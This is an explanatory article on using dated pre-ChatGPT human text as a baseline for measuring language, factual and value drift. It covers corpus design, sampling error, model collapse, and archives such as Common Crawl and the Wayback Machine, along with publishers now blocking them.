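# Using human text from before generative AI as a baseline for measuring cultural drift

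## What a human-text baseline is for

A human-text baseline, or baseline corpus, is a fixed, dated collection of human writing that researchers compare with later writing. The need for one arose after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. Since then, a growing share of new text has come wholly or partly from such programs. To find out whether they have changed public language, knowledge or opinion, researchers need a record of what those were like before.

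ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text as closely as possible. To write, the program repeatedly picks a likely next word and adds it to the text. A model with only this training would roughly reproduce the habits of the writing it came from. Developers then train commercial models further towards answers that human raters like, which moves the models' habits away from those of ordinary writers. In a well-known example from *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT often picks "delve" where "explore" or "examine" would do. "Delve" is a marker word, one that models use far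 more often than people did.

A corpus is a collection of texts for study, and researchers calculate word frequencies by counting the words in it. If a word occurs 60 times in a baseline corpus of 20 million words, its frequency is 3 per million. If it occurs 480 times in 20 million words of later text, its frequency has risen to 24 per million, eight times as high. The reference distribution is the table of all these frequencies for the baseline corpus, and drift is any measured change from it. Researchers can also include features other than words, such as the share of texts that discuss vaccines, that give a certain year for a battle, or that side with the tenant in a dispute over rent.

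A reference distribution describes only the writers and genres it was drawn from. In *Language models and language change*, a review of the evidence, Trott doubts that "human text" is a useful category at all, because people differ from one another and each person writes differently on different occasions. Newspaper editorials from 2019 are a suitable baseline for later newspaper editorials, but comparing chat messages with them would show many differences that language models did not cause.

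### The comparison with low-background steel

The usual analogy for such a collection is steel made before the first nuclear explosions, in 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. After the explosions, the air carried radioactive particles, and some of them stayed in the metal. The amounts are harmless to people but can disturb a sensitive instrument. *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) describes the rooms where US Department of Energy sites measure traces of radioactive material inside people's bodies. Many of these rooms are shielded with steel from before the Second World War, because lower background radiation lets the detector pick up smaller amounts. The steel for one of them, in Richland, Washington, came from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

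Several people thought of treating old text in the same way. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) recounts the history. Pant is a former technology chief of The New York Times and has also advised a firm that brings publishers and AI developers together. The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald made a similar comparison on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and now a board member of the internet company Cloudflare, started a website to list sources of text from before widespread AI generation. He described the site in a blog post of 10 June 2025. When programmers discussed the post on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that he was not "allergic" to AI content and that the idea was "to keep track of stuff that we know humans made".

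The analogy holds for scarcity. Nobody can produce more text from 2019 or more steel from 1935, and both are valuable because of when they were made.

The analogy with pre-war steel fails on the point that matters most for measurement, because language changes over time. A steel plate from 1935 still shields a detector as well as it did when new, but English from 2019 lacks the words that came out of the events of 2024. Slang, spelling and political vocabulary also change every year, so there would be some gap between text from 2019 and text from 2026 even without language models. For many purposes, the fairer comparison is with a projected trend, which estimates where a measure would be today if its earlier course had continued.

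The two kinds of pollution also behave differently. Fallout peaked in 1963 and has since dropped by more than 95 per cent, according to BBC Science Focus' *Why WWII shipwrecks could soon help solve a cosmic mystery*, and new steel is now clean enough for most uses. Pant points out that even some dark-matter physicists have built with newly made low-background steel. There is no sign yet that model-written text will become rarer in the same way. People still write without models, but a paragraph has no property like radioactivity that can be measured to show its origin, and a formulaic style doesn't prove where it came from. Text from before generative AI isn't entirely free of machine writing either, since the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015.

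### Four routes from models into culture

Language models contribute to cultural drift most directly through text they write outright, such as a product description or a summary of a football match. This text changes what people read, but it may not change how they write. Trott distinguishes these two effects, noting that the proportion of machine text around a person can rise a lot without changing that person's own sense of the language.

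Models also edit people's drafts, and the result is hard to classify as human or machine text because the ideas are the person's but some of the words are not. Yakura and colleagues had ChatGPT edit texts by human writers and counted the words in both versions. They scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its odds of appearing in the edited versions to its odds of appearing in the originals, so a word that is equally common in both scores about zero. "Delve" had the highest score.

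People may then adopt models' habits in speech and writing they produce without a model. Trott argues that this can happen on a large scale only if many people in some field use models, the models' text differs from what those people would have produced anyway, and recent exposure to it influences their own language. Yakura and colleagues tested for the effect in transcripts of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. For each marker word, they built a comparison series by combining words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same course before November 2022. In the academic talks, "delve" rose clearly above its comparison series, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). The gap was wider when they placed the break at ChatGPT's release date than at any other date they tried. Use of many other high-scoring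 words grew by about 25 to 50 per cent a year, though some did not change.

Academic speakers may be reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, so the podcasts are the better test of imitation, and the team kept only those with dialogue. The rise in "delve" was statistically significant in podcasts on education and business (p = 0.04 for each) and in those on science and technology (p = 0.03). Podcasts about sport (p = 0.66) and religion (p = 0.29) showed no significant rise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a common correction for testing five topics at once would require a p-value below 0.01, and none of the five reaches it. The talks are good evidence that something changed in late 2022. It is plausible that the change has spread to unscripted conversation, but this is less well supported.

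Finally, developers collect new text from the web and train new models on it, including whatever earlier models wrote, edited or inspired. Yakura and colleagues call the result a "closed cultural feedback loop". They add that if people have absorbed the habits of models, a developer who removed every machine-written page would still train new models on some of those habits, through text written by humans. Some researchers suspect that the same loop could fix opinions in place, an idea they call the lock-in hypothesis.

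### Model collapse, and two uses of old text

AI developers have their own reason to worry about this loop, which can cause a failure known as model collapse. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of human writing, and a very crude model estimates word frequencies from a sample of a million words. The chance that the sample does not contain the word is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If the word is missing, the model sets its frequency at zero and never writes it, and a second model trained only on the first one's output cannot recover it. Losses can therefore accumulate over generations. Real models do not assign exact zeros, but uncommon words, facts and styles still tend to become rarer.

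In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported such a decline in a small language model, OPT-125m. According to Pant, they trained it over successive generations on text derived from WikiText-2, a standard dataset. The model got worse both when each generation was trained only on generated text and when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mixture.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year with experiments that kept all the original data and added each new batch of generated text to it. The collapse experiments had mostly replaced the old data with the new. With the original data kept, the models' test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, stopped worsening from one generation to the next. The rare word is never wholly lost because the original sample stays in the pool, although the word's share shrinks. The original data in these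 language experiments was TinyStories, a collection generated by a model, so the result supports keeping the original data but does not show whether people need to have written it.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of handling data. Pant, who updated the essay in September 2026, concludes that no fixed share of old material can guarantee success and that developers have to test the mixtures they use. Ordinary practice also suggests that machine text is not always harmful. A participant in the thread on frontpage remarked that developers routinely train small models on the output of other models, and that this seems to work quite well. Graham-Cumming recalled that in the early 2000s his spam filter, POPFile, did well when it retrained on its own classifications, as long as it used only the high-confidence ones. Much seems to depend on which output is selected.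 Collapse now looks like a risk of reusing machine text carelessly, and a store of human text is one of several protections against it.

Participants in that thread disagreed about what Graham-Cumming's collection was for. One thought the aim was "avoiding training AI on its own output". Another answered that it was research, since linguists would not want machine text in their databases of word frequencies. Both are real uses, but they make different demands on the material. Training data has to be plentiful and good. Developers can filter it, correct it, mix it with synthetic text, and drop it if the next model does as well without it. A baseline for measurement can be quite small, but its date and origin have to be known, and its contents must not change, even to correct mistakes. Pant imagines a local newspaper that reports 300 people at a council hearing and corrects the figure to 30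 the next day. A developer who wants a model to give the right answer needs only the corrected figure. Someone who wants to know how often newspapers made errors in 2019, and how quickly they corrected them, needs both reports and the link between them.

The value of old text as a baseline does not depend on the argument over model collapse. Even if engineers solved that problem completely, it would still be unclear whether people's writing had changed.

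### Homogenisation, factual drift and value drift

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety among texts by different authors. If a hundred students writing about the same novel used to open their essays in ninety different ways, and a hundred now use only forty, the essays have homogenised, even if each one is better. Variety could also increase. Trott sets out a "nova hypothesis", in which models that adapt to their users would split the language into a vast number of private varieties, but thinks most of the research so far favours homogenisation.

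Factual drift is a change in what texts assert about matters whose truth has not changed. If 99 out of 100 baseline texts that date the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge give the correct year, 1932, and only 93 out of 100 later texts do, factual drift has occurred. A participant in the thread on frontpage described how it can begin. They had asked several chatbots which MS-DOS productivity program contained a game of Connect Four, and the chatbots kept giving different wrong answers. The correct answer is AutoSketch, a drawing program. Once somebody quotes a wrong answer online, later writers and later models can take it for a source.

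Value drift is a change in the moral, political or emotional positions that texts express. Suppose advice columnists once told four in ten readers with a dishonest relative to confront that relative, and now tell two in ten to do so and the rest to be patient. Language models could be responsible, since Yakura and colleagues note that ChatGPT keeps a polite, conciliatory tone and avoids confrontation. But people may have become less confrontational for other reasons, or the columnists may be getting milder cases.

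Measuring drift shows how much text has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Pant objects to calling text "contaminated" unless the speaker can name the defect, such as errors, lost variety or help that the author did not disclose, and anyone who calls drift harmful should likewise name the defect. Texts also drift when a long-standing error disappears from them, or when people who learned English late in life begin to publish in it with a model's help. Some of the lost variety may be variety in grammatical mistakes. The measurement also doesn't identify the cause. Model-induced drift is only the part that would not have happened without language models, and counts from the two collections can't isolate it without some estimate of what people would have written otherwise.

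## Choosing the cutoff date and the kinds of text to keep

An earlier cutoff date keeps out more machine-written text, but it leaves more years of ordinary language change between the baseline and the present.

The usual candidates for the cutoff are the release dates of three OpenAI models. GPT-2 came out in February 2019. Until about then, according to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), a language model working alone could not write a long coherent text because its output strayed from the topic and style of the opening. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, more than two years before it released ChatGPT.

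| Baseline ends just before | Machine text kept out | Human text given up, compared with November 2022 | Gap to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Nearly all fluent text that a model generated from scratch | Almost four years | Almost eight years |
| GPT-3 (mid-2020) | Output of commercial text generators | About two and a half years | About six and a half years |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Output of chatbots in mass use | None | Four years |

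The earlier dates do keep out more AI-generated text, but it is hard to estimate how much. In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day across more than 300 applications. Many of those words went into private conversations and search tools, and nobody knows how many ended up on public pages. The drawback of an early date is easier to see. A baseline that stops in January 2019 predates the pandemic, so the word "lockdown" in an article from 2026 would look like drift.

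For most purposes, November 2022 is the better cutoff, as long as each text is dated. A researcher can then repeat the analysis using only the texts written before 2019. If the result stays the same, early generated text is unlikely to have caused it.

### Machine influence before 2022

Some text from before GPT-2 was also produced by machines, since free machine translation has been online since late 1997. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for machine translation in web pages that the archive Common Crawl collected between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another, across 90 languages. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages scored 68.3 on an automatic measure of translation quality, against 74.5 for those in only two, which suggests that machines had produced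 most of the many-language versions. The average group spanned 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

The team concluded that machine translation accounts for a large share of the whole web in smaller languages. The evidence is indirect, since the quality score also comes from a model, but it fits what they found when they looked up some of the sentences. Most came from low-effort articles, such as six tips for new boat owners, which somebody had probably published in English to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk. English is less affected, but a web baseline in a smaller language could consist largely of translated English spam even if every page dates from before 2020.

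English collections also contain other machine text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a set of English pages from an April 2019 crawl that developers have used to train language models. Google's patent search, which translates foreign patents by machine, contributed more text than any other site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, although humans may have translated some of those. Software had converted scans of many of the older patents to text, introducing misspellings and dropping words.

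In scientific journals, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (*Tortured phrases*, 2021) found strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". They suspected that authors had run text through paraphrasing or translation software. The phrases were especially common in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, where the median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. By 2025, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), a detector had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five such phrases, and journals had retracted only 2,900 of them. Wholly fake papers from programs like SCIgen, which fills sentence templates with random jargon, were much rarer. Cabanac and colleagues cite an estimate of about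 four per million papers.

The influence of software is hardest to remove from text that people typed themselves. By 2019 Gmail was using a neural language model to suggest endings for its users' sentences (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested the effect of such suggestions by asking people to caption photographs with no suggestions, with three suggested next words at all times, as on a phone, or with suggestions only when the program's confidence was high. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the program had not predicted. The program had made the captions more uniform even though people wrote them.

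### A decline that began before ChatGPT

A study of academic English shows how much these older tools may matter. People who learn English as a second language often carry over habits from their first. Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles, for example, and their speakers tend to use "a" and "the" less often in English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) measured whether such traces are fading by testing how well a classifier can identify an author's native language (L1) from a paper's title and abstract.

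Utami and Sasano built two classifiers by training existing language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 1,600 abstracts from 1999 to 2021, with 200 for each of eight native-language groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The test papers came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, with 50 per group from each of three periods. The periods are divided at 2016, when Google introduced neural machine translation, and at 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Since nobody had recorded the authors' native languages, Utami and Sasano inferred them from names and employers, and kept a paper only if this information pointed to the same country for all its main authors.

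They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. For Japanese, precision is the share of papers labelled Japanese that really are, and recall is the share of Japanese papers that get the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
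| Gemma-3-12B | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.598 |

Qwen's score fell by about 11 points in total and Gemma's by about 12, mostly before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Between the early and middle periods, the scores fell by 9 and 10 points, and the corresponding drops in accuracy were statistically significant (p = 0.022 and 0.008). Between the middle and late periods, the scores fell by less than 2 points, and the change in accuracy was not significant for either classifier (p = 0.66 and 0.31).

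The groups differed a great deal. With Qwen, the score for Japanese authors dropped from 0.758 to 0.553 and then to 0.462. With Gemma, the score for British English dropped from 0.565 to 0.235, and the model mostly misclassified it as American English. The Chinese score held steady or rose, perhaps because researchers in China use different tools, though Utami and Sasano call this speculative.

They also had three language models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to bringing the text up to publication standard. On the papers from before 2016, rewriting cut F1 by 15 to 35 points, more than the whole decline across the three periods. Models can therefore erase these traces very effectively. The abstracts that real authors wrote have lost far less, presumably because many authors use no model and others use one for only a few sentences.

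The small drop after 2022 does not prove that language models had no effect. With 400 test papers per period, the test could have missed a fall of up to 8 points in Qwen's accuracy between the last two periods. Some of the 400 were duplicates, because the archive held too few papers for some groups. The classifiers are also flawed, and in the latest period Qwen labelled about 106 papers Korean when only 50 were. The larger fall coincides with neural translation, but research topics changed too, and the study compared broad periods without testing other break dates.

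Even so, the result is a strong argument against using a single snapshot as the baseline. A researcher who compared papers from 2010 with papers from 2025 would find a loss of 11 points and might blame ChatGPT for all of it. If the same researcher started from 2020, they would find almost no change and miss a decline that was already well under way. A series of dated samples, beginning some years before 2016, would show both the decline and its timing. Researchers also need such a series to project a trend, because they can't estimate a rate of change from one date.

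### Balanced and representative corpora

A series is useful only if its contents stay comparable from year to year. The compiler of a balanced corpus fixes the share of each genre in advance, while a representative corpus matches the shares in some real population of texts, such as everything published in Britain in a given year.

The Brown Corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s, is the classic balanced design. It has 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, spread over many genres. Later compilers have used the same design for other years and countries, as Paul Baker did with BE21 for British English around 2021. Milička and colleagues chose BE21 as their human reference partly because its date makes it "likely purely human-authored". The "likely" is needed because GPT-3 and Smart Compose were already available by then. They also left all translations out of their Czech reference.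 The weakness of the Brown design is its size, only about a million words.

The Corpus of Historical American English is larger and takes a similar approach, keeping its mix of genres roughly steady from decade to decade. It holds about 475 million words from the 1820s to the 2010s. *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, a guide to this and related collections, describes it as about 100 times as large as any other structured corpus of English for those years.

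Google Books is far bigger, with half a trillion English words in its 2012 version, but its mix of genres changes over time. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, showed how badly this can mislead. The collection counts each book once, so a bestseller has no more weight than a book nobody read. It also took in a growing proportion of scientific texts during the twentieth century. Capitalised "Figure" overtook "figure" in the 1960s, as you would expect from captions and references in technical writing. The biggest changes between the 1950s and the 1980s were increases in opening and closing brackets. Even the first version of the "English Fiction" data set contained so much medical writing that "patients" was among its fastest-growing words.

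In an earlier study, researchers found from these numbers that mentions of later years declined faster than mentions of earlier ones, and inferred that society was forgetting its past more quickly. Pechenick and colleagues traced much of this pattern to citations in scientific papers, so that inference has little support.

More recently the mix has shifted the other way. Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, estimated that fiction made up about 5 per cent of the collection until 1975 and about 35 per cent in recent years. Suppose writers consistently use a word 100 times per million words in fiction and 20 times per million elsewhere. The change in mix alone would double the word's overall frequency, from 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24 per million to 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 20 = 48 per million.

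Scheffer's team were studying a rise in words about emotion and intuition since the 1980s, so this was a serious threat to their result. They checked fiction and non-fiction separately and found the rise in both, though it was weaker in non-fiction. *The New York Times* showed a similar trend, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to the mix alone. Another team's related claim, that phrases typical of distorted thinking have surged, is still disputed. *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) attributes that surge to the changing contents of the collection, but the original team rejects this explanation.

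A balanced corpus is safer for measuring drift because a fixed mix of genres cannot produce this kind of false trend. It is a poor guide to what the public as a whole was writing or reading, but if the compiler labels every text by genre, anyone who knows the real shares can correct for this. They can multiply the frequency in each genre by that genre's share and add up the results, as in the fiction example.

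Counting words is a more reliable way to measure changes in usage than asking a language model. *Corpora and AI / LLMs* reports a test of GPT-4o on eight adjectives that had lost at least half their frequency in online news between 2010 and 2024. The model identified the decline in only two, and classified "ignorant", "hypocritical" and "inept" as having become more common. One possible reason is that there is more text from recent years, so raw counts go up even when the frequency per million words goes down.

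### Whose writing is missing

Old text survives unevenly, and web collections make the gaps worse. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3 per cent of a sample of pages from C4 were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a poor guide to where an author lives, since many sites rent space abroad, but foreign hosting can hardly explain differences this large.

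Cleaning also removes text. C4's filter deleted any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. When Dodge's team sorted a sample of the deleted pages by subject, only 31 per cent fell into mainly sexual groups, and other groups concerned medicine, science and law. The filter removed 42 per cent of the pages that a dialect classifier identified as African American English and 32 per cent of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent for white-aligned English. After cleaning, African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the collection. If later text includes more of these writers, a comparison with C4 would show drift that comes only from the filter.

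Public archives contain very little private writing, such as letters, work emails and messages between friends, and there are good privacy reasons not to share what they do have. This gap is serious because typing suggestions reached email and phones years before ChatGPT. Television, films and podcasts can partly substitute for records of everyday speech. The TV Corpus has 325 million words of informal dialogue from the 1950s to the 2010s, and the Movies Corpus has about 200 million from the 1930s onwards, but screenwriters wrote most of those lines. Podcasts are closer to ordinary talk, but they only cover people who make podcasts.

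No baseline will fill all these gaps, but a narrow one, such as Nigerian newspapers from 2012 to 2022, is still sound for comparison with later text of the same kind.

### How much text is enough

The amount of text needed depends on how rare the feature is. A word that people use twice per million words should appear about 20 times in a corpus of 10 million words. If the occurrences are independent, the count will typically vary by its square root, which is about 4.5, giving an error of 22 per cent. A billion words should contain 2,000 examples, with an error of about 45, or 2 per cent. In a corpus the size of BE21, the expected count is 2 and the error is 71 per cent, so it is useful for grammar and common words but not for rare ones.

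The difference between two counts has a larger error than either count alone. Suppose the word becomes 50% more common, rising from 20 examples to 30 in two samples of 10 million words each. The difference is 10 and its error is √(20 + 30), or about 7, so chance could easily produce it. With a billion words in each sample, the difference is 1,000 and its error is about 71, so the change is too large for chance to explain.

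The true error is larger than this because a writer who uses an unusual word once is likely to use it again in the same document. If the 20 examples come from five documents with four in each, they count as only five independent events, and the error is 1/√5, or 45 per cent. More generally, if x is the number of examples in each document, the relative error is roughly √(Σx²)/Σx.

In an extreme case from Google Books, Pechenick and colleagues found that "Lanny" was more frequent than "Hitler" in the later version of the fiction data for most of the Second World War. The novelist Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. Because the count of "Lanny" was large, the simple formula gave it a tiny error, but the count reflected one man's choices, and more of his text would not have helped. The remedies are to take short extracts from many authors,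 to count how many documents contain a word as well as how often it occurs, and to estimate errors by resampling whole documents or authors instead of single words.

### A specification for a usable baseline

A baseline that avoids most of these problems would meet the following conditions:

- It covers every year from about 2010 to November 2022, and each text has its own date, with evidence for it. The date of a web crawl is not enough, since many pages are years older than the crawl.
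- The mix of genres, countries and languages is the same every year, and each text has a label for all three.
- No author or publication supplies more than a small, fixed share of any year's words. One extract of about 2,000 words per text is a reasonable default.
- Each year has enough text for the rarest feature of interest. An error of 10 per cent on a word used twice per million takes 50 million words if the examples are independent, and 200 million if they come in fours.
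- Translations, scanned pages and known template text have labels, so that researchers can leave them out and see whether the result changes.
- An unfiltered copy exists alongside any cleaned one, with a record of what each filter removed.
- The documentation names the groups and kinds of writing that the collection lacks.

Few existing collections meet all of these conditions. When a compromise is necessary, size is usually the best condition to relax, because researchers can calculate the wider margin of error from a small sample but could mistake an unrecorded change in the mix of texts for cultural drift.

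## The archives that exist and the threats to them

No archive meets every condition in that list, but several large ones hold enough dated text for a baseline. The sizes in the table are approximate.

| Archive | Size and dates | Access | Suited to measuring | Not suited to measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Over a trillion page copies, 1996 onwards | Free to read; limits on bulk downloads | Changes to a particular page or site | Overall word frequencies, as coverage is uneven |
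| Common Crawl | Over 300 billion page copies, 2008 onwards | Free bulk download | Vocabulary of the open web | Writing behind paywalls and logins |
| English Wikipedia dump, August 2022 | 6.5 million articles | Free to copy, with credit | Factual claims | Opinion, conversation, individual style |
| Project Gutenberg | Over 75,000 books, mostly from before 1930 | Free bulk download | Older literary English | Usage just before ChatGPT |
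| HathiTrust | Over 18 million scanned volumes, mostly 19th and 20th century | Full text if out of copyright; otherwise search and word counts | Long trends in books | Informal or online writing |
| UK legal-deposit web archive | Yearly crawls of British sites, 2013 onwards | Mostly in library reading rooms | British websites, including small ones | Anything that needs bulk export |
| PubMed | 35 million records by the end of 2022 | Free bulk download | Style of medical abstracts | Full papers, popular writing |
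| arXiv | 2.2 million papers by the end of 2022, from 1991 | Free to read; licences differ on sharing | Full scientific papers, with dated versions | Fields outside science and mathematics |
| GitHub Arctic Code Vault | 21 terabytes, 2 February 2020 | Film reels in a mine | Nothing routinely; it is a reserve copy | Change over time |

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, runs the Wayback Machine. Each copy of a page has a capture date, the day the Archive stored it, so a reader can follow one article through its revisions. Publishers can archive their own stories, as Fortune (2026) observed, but an outside copy is harder to tamper with and lets readers see what the publishers changed after publication.

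Common Crawl, another non-profit, is easier to analyse because it releases its pages in bulk, usually a few billion at a time. The crawl of September and October 2022 was the last to finish before ChatGPT came out. The next one ran from late November into December, so it includes pages collected before and after the cutoff date.

The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes dumps, which are complete copies of Wikipedia's text. It keeps only recent ones on its servers, so anyone who wants the August 2022 dump depends on copies that other people saved. Researchers can instead use the full-history dump, which includes every revision with its timestamp, to rebuild most articles as they stood on any given day. But it omits articles that administrators have since deleted, including many hoaxes and badly sourced pages, so a study of factual errors would find too few in the rebuilt version.

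Legal-deposit laws require publishers to give copies of their work to national libraries, and many countries have extended these laws to websites. Libraries can therefore collect sites without asking each owner, although the same laws often restrict who may read the collections. Danish libraries, which began collecting websites in 2005, let approved researchers use their collection remotely, while British libraries generally require a visit.

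PubMed, an index of medical research, and arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before formal publication, come closest to what a baseline needs. Both cover the years before 2022 without gaps, and their records are labeled by date and subject. This is one reason so much research on language models' influence concerns scientific writing, which is a small and unusual part of the language.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, copied its active public projects onto film and put the reels in the Arctic Code Vault, in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The collection includes programmers' comments and instructions as well as code. Nobody can search it remotely, but it could survive the loss of every online copy.

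### Why wordfreq stopped

Some baselines consist only of counts. The programmer Robyn Speer built wordfreq, a free dataset of word frequencies in more than 40 languages, from books, news, subtitles, Wikipedia, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. She dropped the highest and lowest figures for each word and averaged the rest, so that one odd source wouldn't distort the result. If a word appeared 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 times per million words in five sources, its frequency would be 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5.

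In September 2024 Speer announced in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that the data would stay as it was in 2021. Her main reason was that generated text had polluted the web. She could usually recognise the spam that had always been there, but model-written text looks like ordinary writing. Her averaging method, which protects against one bad source, could not have solved this because generated text was entering several sources at once.

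She had also lost wordfreq's two main sources of conversational language, because Twitter had closed its free data feed and Reddit had stopped providing public archives. Her last reason was ethical. Collecting large amounts of text used to be uncontroversial, she wrote, but most of the tools for it now serve generative AI and "people are quite rightly on the defensive". She did not want to work on anything that could benefit generative AI or be confused with it.

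Speer doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. Her doubt is fair for the open web but too pessimistic in general, since researchers can still record conversations or collect writing under supervision. Her decision left a useful baseline because nobody will add later text to it, although, like any single snapshot, it can't show a trend.

John Graham-Cumming's list of sources from before widespread AI generation includes wordfreq, the August 2022 Wikipedia dump, Project Gutenberg and the Arctic Code Vault. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, wants to keep recording the web through the AI period, whether people or machines wrote what is published there. Measuring drift takes both kinds of collection, because even a perfect record of 2019 has to be compared with a similar record of 2026. The later record is now harder to make.

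### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

Most websites have a file called robots.txt, which their owners use to ask named crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) to stay away from all or part of the site. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, checked these files for 1,167 news sites and found that 241 sites, in nine countries, disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper chain in the United States, owned 87 per cent of the 241, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

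By May the count had reached 382, including 342 local outlets. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, reported that the additions included papers owned by McClatchy, Advance Local and two subsidiaries of the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. The count rose by 141 partly because the reporters had added some sites from outside the original database and one more family of crawlers to their search. Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine doesn't use one of the crawler names on the reporters' list, so some of the blocks may have no effect.

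Other publishers have gone beyond robots.txt. *The New York Times* blocks the Archive's crawlers. *The Guardian* has had its articles removed from one of the Wayback Machine's search interfaces, though its home pages and topic pages remain. Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register* gets a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". Blocking crawlers prevents new copies but leaves older ones, such as those from 2019, available for a baseline, while an exclusion hides the older copies too.

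The publishers want to decide who uses their work and to be paid for it. Several are suing AI companies for training on their articles without permission, and they don't want those companies to get the same articles from a library. A spokesperson for the *Times* said that the Wayback Machine "provides unfettered access to Times content". *The Guardian* acted after finding in its logs that the Archive visited its site often. According to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026), the Baltimore Banner was worried instead that chatbots would cite the wrong source for its reporting.

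Graham called these fears "understandable, but unfounded" in *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), an article for Techdirt. He wrote that the Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping, and its terms allow only scholarship and research. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles through the Wayback Machine, and *The Guardian* said it had not documented a case.

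The publishers' concern still has some basis. In 2023 *The Washington Post* analysed C4, a training dataset made from a 2019 web crawl, and found that the Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th among some 15 million sites. Developers have therefore trained models on at least some of its copies. But blocking the Archive now is a weak defence, since a robots.txt rule only stops crawlers that obey it. A website manager commented under the first Techdirt article that AI crawlers had got around every block by switching to new addresses, including those of home internet connections. The same commenter suggested that publishers give the Archive a private feed, which it would store and open to researchers later. This would meet most of the publishers' objections without leaving a gap in the record, although they would have to trust the Archive to keep the feed closed until then.

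The gap affects some kinds of publisher more than others. Mike Masnick, who wrote the first Techdirt article, warned that future historians might have copies of content farms and conspiracy sites from 2025 but not of the *Times*. In a study of drift, this would create a false trend, as the changing share of fiction did in Google Books. If careful local reporting drops out of the archive and generated pages stay, archived news will seem to have become less accurate even if no newspaper has changed.

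### Overloaded servers and dead links

Crawlers that gather training data can also make an archive unusable by requesting pages faster than its servers can supply them. *Can Archives Remain Open in the Age of AI?* (Martinez, 2026) described repeated outages at the online archives of the New School, a university in New York. One student tried to view architectural drawings that the archive had digitised in 2016, but the page kept crashing, so she booked a visit to see them on paper, as other researchers have done.

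Martinez gives no traffic figures, but the problem is widespread. In a 2025 survey of 43 institutions by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with museums and libraries, 39 reported a recent increase in traffic, and most of those blamed AI crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation said that year that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to look at popular pages, which nearby servers store copies of, while bots also request obscure pages that have to come from the central servers.

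Defences against bots can also shut out researchers. Another commenter on Techdirt complained that the Internet Archive had blocked them for 15 minutes after they read two articles, and then for longer. This is one person's account, but a limit on requests will hinder anybody who needs thousands of pages.

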